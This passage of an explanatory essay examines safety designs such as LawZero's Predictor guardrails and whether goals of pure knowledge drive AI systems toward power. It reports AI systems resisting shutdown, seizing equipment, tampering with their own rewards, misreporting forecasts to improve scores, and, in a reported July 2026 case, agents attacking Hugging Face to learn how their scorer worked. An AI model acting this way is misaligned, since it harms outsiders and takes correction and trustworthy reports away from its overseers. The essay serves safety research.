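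LawZero faces a harder choice about speed. If people approve every test, the system keeps Karnofsky's separation between advice and action but may be much slower than its competitors. If the scaffold runs the tests, the system will be faster but will be an agent, and the safety theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

### Extending the design to agents

Bengio and his colleagues don't want to rule out agents. In 2025, they suggested that a good starting point for a safer agent would be a Scientist AI that people had turned into an agent and surrounded with its own guardrails. In the 2026 design, a scaffold can also ask an untrusted agent for proposals and have the Predictor estimate the harm each might do. The agent could then be creative without deciding by itself which proposals to carry out. Bengio and his colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least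 as capable as the agent it checks, so a weak Predictor would not be enough.

A guardrail is harder to apply to agents for two reasons. First, a system that answers questions can usually stay safe by not answering, but a self-driving car can't just stop steering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore calls for a cautious default action in such cases, such as slowing down and pulling over. Second, agents take many actions, and small risks can add up. Suppose the odds of a disaster start at 1 to 10,000, and the guardrail allows any action that raises the odds by less than 1%. If 1,000 actions each raised them by almost that much, the odds could reach about 2 to 1 in favour of disaster. Bengio and his co-authors suggest setting a fixed limit on the total risk from all the system's actions, but they leave the full safety case for agents to future work.

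### What has been tested

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments. It specifies what the software that marks observations and claims must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and includes testing each component at increasing scales. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their 2025 proposal, researchers had used related methods to generate causal theories in particular fields, but only theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to handle.

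Some of the assumptions would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask a Predictor whether a treatment works and, separately, whether a doctor would say that it does, then check whether it distinguishes the two questions in fields where nearly all its data are claims. They could also rephrase or translate a question and see whether the probability changes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes tests of both kinds.

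The BED-LLM experiment, which was done outside LawZero, is some evidence that a system can work well when a predictor supplies the probabilities and a fixed rule makes the choices. But the experiment used a guessing game, where a bad question harms nobody, so it couldn't show whether the separation makes a system safer.

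## Whether a goal of knowing leads to action on the world

A hospital program that orders tests until it is 99% sure what is causing a rash has an epistemic goal and no world goal. A system with only epistemic goals could still affect the world beyond its tests, because learning uses equipment, electricity and time, and the system could take a great deal of these from people who need them.

### Why an information-seeker might want power

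*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power help with almost any final goal. Knowledge seems to be no exception. A system learns nothing while it is off, learns faster with more instruments, and learns more if it can read private records. The argument needs three premises:

- **A long horizon.** The system counts what it will learn much later, so preparing now can pay off.
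- **Wide affordances.** It can take over equipment, get into records or interfere with its off switch.
- **No cost on side effects.** It loses nothing by its own reckoning when other people do.

Suppose the telescope program learns 2 bits about its stars each night. It could instead spend one night taking over a second telescope, learning nothing that night but 4 bits on every later night. Over *n* nights, observing yields 2*n* bits and the takeover yields 4(*n* − 1), so the takeover yields more if the program has more than two nights. Over 100 nights, it yields 396 bits instead of 200. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. If the operators plan to stop the program after ten nights, it would learn only 20 bits, but if it can spend one night preventing this, it would learn 198 bits over 100 nights.

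The takeover makes sense only if all the premises hold. A program that counts only tonight's learning will observe instead, because observing yields 2 bits tonight and the takeover yields none. A program with no access to the second telescope can't take it. If the designers subtract 3 bits from the program's score for every night it uses someone else's telescope, the penalty outweighs the extra 2 bits. But penalties cover only the side effects that the designers thought of, and a penalty for telescope time doesn't protect the off switch.

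It also matters how certain the system must be before it stops. The hospital program stops at 99%. A program told to become as certain as possible would keep testing, because going from 99% to 99.9% removes another 0.07 bits of uncertainty, and if tests have no downside, any gain justifies another test.

### Choosing one approved query at a time

A system can choose observations well without planning far ahead or having a wide range of actions available. Suppose a program can only make queries from a list that people have written and approved. At each step, it picks the query with the largest expected information gain, as if that query were the last, and then updates its probabilities.

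For the factory rash, it would choose the antibiotic over the cream. Buying a laboratory isn't on the list, and if someone added it by mistake, its expected gain would be zero, because a laboratory reveals nothing about the rash until somebody uses it. Preventing a shutdown would have zero expected gain for the same reason.

The drawback of this safety is that the program never prepares, so people would have to schedule steps like the telescope program's photograph of a reference star. The list also has to exclude harmful tests, since the program would choose a painful test over a painless one that was slightly less informative. A query such as "write to a colleague" hardly restricts the program if it composes the letter, because a threat might get a more informative reply than a polite request.

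How the program was trained also matters. A network rewarded in training for the total information it gathered over a year might learn to prepare for later observations, as the glimpse model can, and nobody could tell from the code that runs it that its choices took so long a period into account.

### Agents defined by wanting to know

Computer scientists have studied pure knowledge-seekers by changing the goal of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI assumes that the world follows some rule that a computer could calculate, and it gives each possible rule a starting probability, which is higher for shorter rules. It has unlimited computing power, so no real machine could run it, but researchers can use it to study what a goal would lead to if the agent reasoned without mistakes.

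*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world as well as possible, so the agent needs no teacher to reward it. The agent seeks observations that it thought improbable. This works if each possible world determines exactly what the agent will see, because a surprising observation then rules out every world in which the agent would have seen something else. But in a world with real randomness, the agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, as Orseau explains in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

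Suppose the television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static every second, while a closed drawer is equally likely to be empty or to hold a key. Each pattern has a surprise of 10 bits and the contents of the drawer only 1 bit, so Orseau's agent would watch the television. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore designed an agent that seeks changes in its beliefs about which world it is in. If it gave world *i* the probability *w*(*i*) before an observation and *w*′(*i*) afterwards, it has gained

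Σ *w*′(*i*) log₂ [*w*′(*i*) / *w*(*i*)]

bits. No pattern of static favours one world over another, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it gains nothing. Opening the drawer raises one possibility from 50% to 100%, a gain of 1 bit. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking (2015)* calls the earlier agent entropy-seeking and the later one information-seeking.

Orseau and his co-authors show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. The second result supports part of the argument about power, since the agent protects itself without valuing survival. It avoids traps because they would leave it with less to learn. The result doesn't show how far such an agent would go to protect itself from people.

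### Which agents would deceive themselves

Models like AIXI usually put the agent outside its world, where nothing can interfere with its senses or its program. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dropped this assumption. They gave the agent a *delusion box*, a device that can rewrite its observations before they reach it, and supposed that it had explored enough to be nearly sure the box was there. They then considered four agents that differed in their goals:

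| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Doesn't use it consistently |

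Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the reward-seeker must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let *P* be the probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent could earn honestly if it does. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For example, if it could earn half the maximum honestly, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

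The knowledge-seeker has no reason to use the box, because the box can only show it what it has told the box to show, and it would learn nothing. The prediction-seeker's goal also concerns its own knowledge, but it can be met without learning anything. A reader who wants only to predict the next page correctly, for example, could choose a book of blank pages. Critics of active inference describe a version of this problem, in which an agent avoids surprise by staying in a dark room.

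Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program as well, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive, because it will have all the reward it wants as long as nothing changes it. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, and the threat of death makes it more timid, but it still has to investigate the world outside to meet its goal.

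They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their reasoning supports only the narrower conclusion that it would do what its designers specified. Their arguments are mostly informal, and their knowledge-seeker is the kind that can mistake noise for knowledge. Orseau himself later said that staring at static could count as self-delusion. An agent that is curious about every part of its surroundings, and wants to stay intact while it investigates them, could also do a lot of damage without deceiving itself.

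Knowledge-seekers lack one dangerous motive. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how it gets its rewards. A knowledge-seeker has no reward signal to take over, but it might still have an incentive to control telescopes, laboratories and archives.

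### What thorough exploration risks

An agent can also come to harm by exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed, in any computable world, to eventually do as well as any agent could from the same position. The theorem also assumes that the actual world offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.

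Under these assumptions, every event that the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An agent that could destroy itself, for example, will either be destroyed or lose that ability. Cohen and his co-authors call this loss incapacitation, because an autopilot that couldn't crash a plane would have lost most of its ability to fly one. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will fall into every trap, since some may become inaccessible first.

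The proof depends on remote possibilities. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 1,000 times and gained nothing. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the 1,001st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world can't ignore that one, so it has to press the button again, however many times it has already done so. It therefore tries everything infinitely often. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

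One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Any sensible agent has to leave some questions open. AIXI can do this, which is why it lacks the guarantee. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which it might give 1 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is about 1%. Trying again would lower the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.455 at best, so it stops exploring.

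The theorem concerns agents that explore to earn reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a system that wants only knowledge. But some of the agents with strong guarantees do explore like knowledge-seekers. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq, which explores by going on "expeditions" of one or more steps. The more information Inq expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it. Inq has only a finite amount to learn about which world it is in, so its chance of exploring falls towards zero, but it need not ever stop exploring. For example, an agent that explored with probability 1/*t* at step *t* would explore about 14 times in its first million steps and about 7 more times by step one billion, and would keep exploring ever more rarely after that.

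A pure information-seeker has a reason to avoid a trap it recognises, because the trap would end its learning. But it presumably can't avoid a trap it has no evidence of, so a world full of hidden traps is dangerous for any curious agent.

Cohen and his co-authors also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information Mentee expects from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of Mentee deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents with the stronger guarantee. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but it must be safe because Mentee's exploration is only as cautious as the mentor's choices. Mentee also isn't guaranteed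 to discover what the mentor never tries. Similarly, a program limited to approved queries may never get the observation it most needs.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A learner drawn to static wastes its own time, but a forecaster can do more harm because people act on its forecasts. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that affect the outcomes they describe. They distinguished a forecast that is still right after people react to it from the forecast that scores best when those reactions are taken into account.

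Suppose a widely trusted program forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 10% risk, depositors stay calm and the risk is 10%. If it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99%. Either forecast would be accurate, so an honest program with no preference about the bank could settle on either. It might settle on 99%, for example, because it had learned from a year of panics. A forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling even if nothing in the system favours the result.

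Now suppose the program's training rewarded it for accuracy after publication. On average, a correct forecast of 10% leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what will happen, while a correct forecast of 99% leaves 0.08. The program would do better by announcing the bank's ruin, because ruin is easier to predict. It therefore has an incentive to change the world, although its designers asked only for accuracy.

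Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from intensive care. A hospital uses a program to predict patients' risk of death, and gives extra care to those whose predicted risk is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the program predicts 90%, these patients get the care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. No forecast matches the death rate that follows it. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

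The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. But nobody can check the forecast for the option the hospital rejects, so the program can improve its score by misreporting that forecast. Suppose a shopkeeper is choosing between supplier A, which delivers on time 50% of the time, and supplier B, which does so 25% of the time. If the program reports 20% for A and 25% for B, she will choose B. The program then scores better because B's deliveries are more predictable, with 0.81 bits of uncertainty instead of 1 bit for A, and she never finds out that the forecast for A was false.

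Hudson proposes having at least two programs compete, scoring each on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. Steering the shopkeeper towards B then no longer improves a program's score, because its rival can predict B just as easily. If she goes by the more favourable forecast for each supplier, the rival can also give an honest forecast for A. She will then choose A, and the dishonest program will score 0.32 bits less than its rival. Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this scheme, assuming that all the programs know the true probabilities. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works, so developers can't expect such honesty to arise by accident.

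All of these problems concern questions about the future. A program whose goal is to learn why workers already have a rash can't make the answer simpler by changing what happens next, though it could do harm while investigating. An epistemic goal is therefore safer if the system can't influence the answer. A goal of being certain about tomorrow is much less safe, because the system could become certain by controlling what happens.

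### Learners that came to change their own data

A short horizon may not last if developers select among learners by their results, as David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In one test, learners could take a small gain now or give it up to do better at the next step. Training rewarded them only for the present step, so they should always have taken the immediate gain.

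The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. Some learners began to give up present gains for later ones. If, for example, helping its future self loses a learner 1 point now and adds 3 points at the next step, a learner that always does it averages 2 points a step more than one that never does. The outer loop will copy that learner, even though each learner's own training rewards only present points. In a simulated system for recommending articles, learners trained with strong versions of this outer loop also did better by changing who the users were and what they liked.

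In the experiments, moving learners from one environment to another prevented the effect. A learner that moves doesn't experience the later results of its own choices, so the outer loop doesn't favour learners that prepare for the future. These were very small systems, and some learners failed the test even without an outer loop. But the experiments suggest a risk in relying on a one-step chooser. If a company kept whichever chooser had learned the most by the end of each year, it could end up selecting for choosers that plan over a long horizon. Consequence-invariant training is meant to rule out this kind of selection when training predictors.

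Hudson later tested a related problem with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Networks that could gain by influencing the choice became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but less accurate overall. The decision-maker also did worse with them than with competing networks. Training by competition removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and one version did so faster than removing the incentive. Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training, so these results are evidence about the remedy and don't show how often the problem would arise by itself.

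### An attack to learn about a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have been motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. This is a real case of AI systems harming an outsider to learn something, so it supports the claim that seeking information can lead to intrusive acts when a system has the means.

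However, it doesn't show what a system with only epistemic goals would do. The agents were being evaluated on a task, and knowing how the scorer worked could help them get a high score. They therefore probably sought the information for the sake of the task, just as the woman read about cartilage so she could walk without pain. As in the test of whether she wanted the articles for their own sake, researchers could break the link between the knowledge and the goal by convincing similar agents in a sealed simulation that nothing they learned about the scorer could affect their result. If the agents still tried to break in, that would be much better evidence that curiosity alone can be dangerous.
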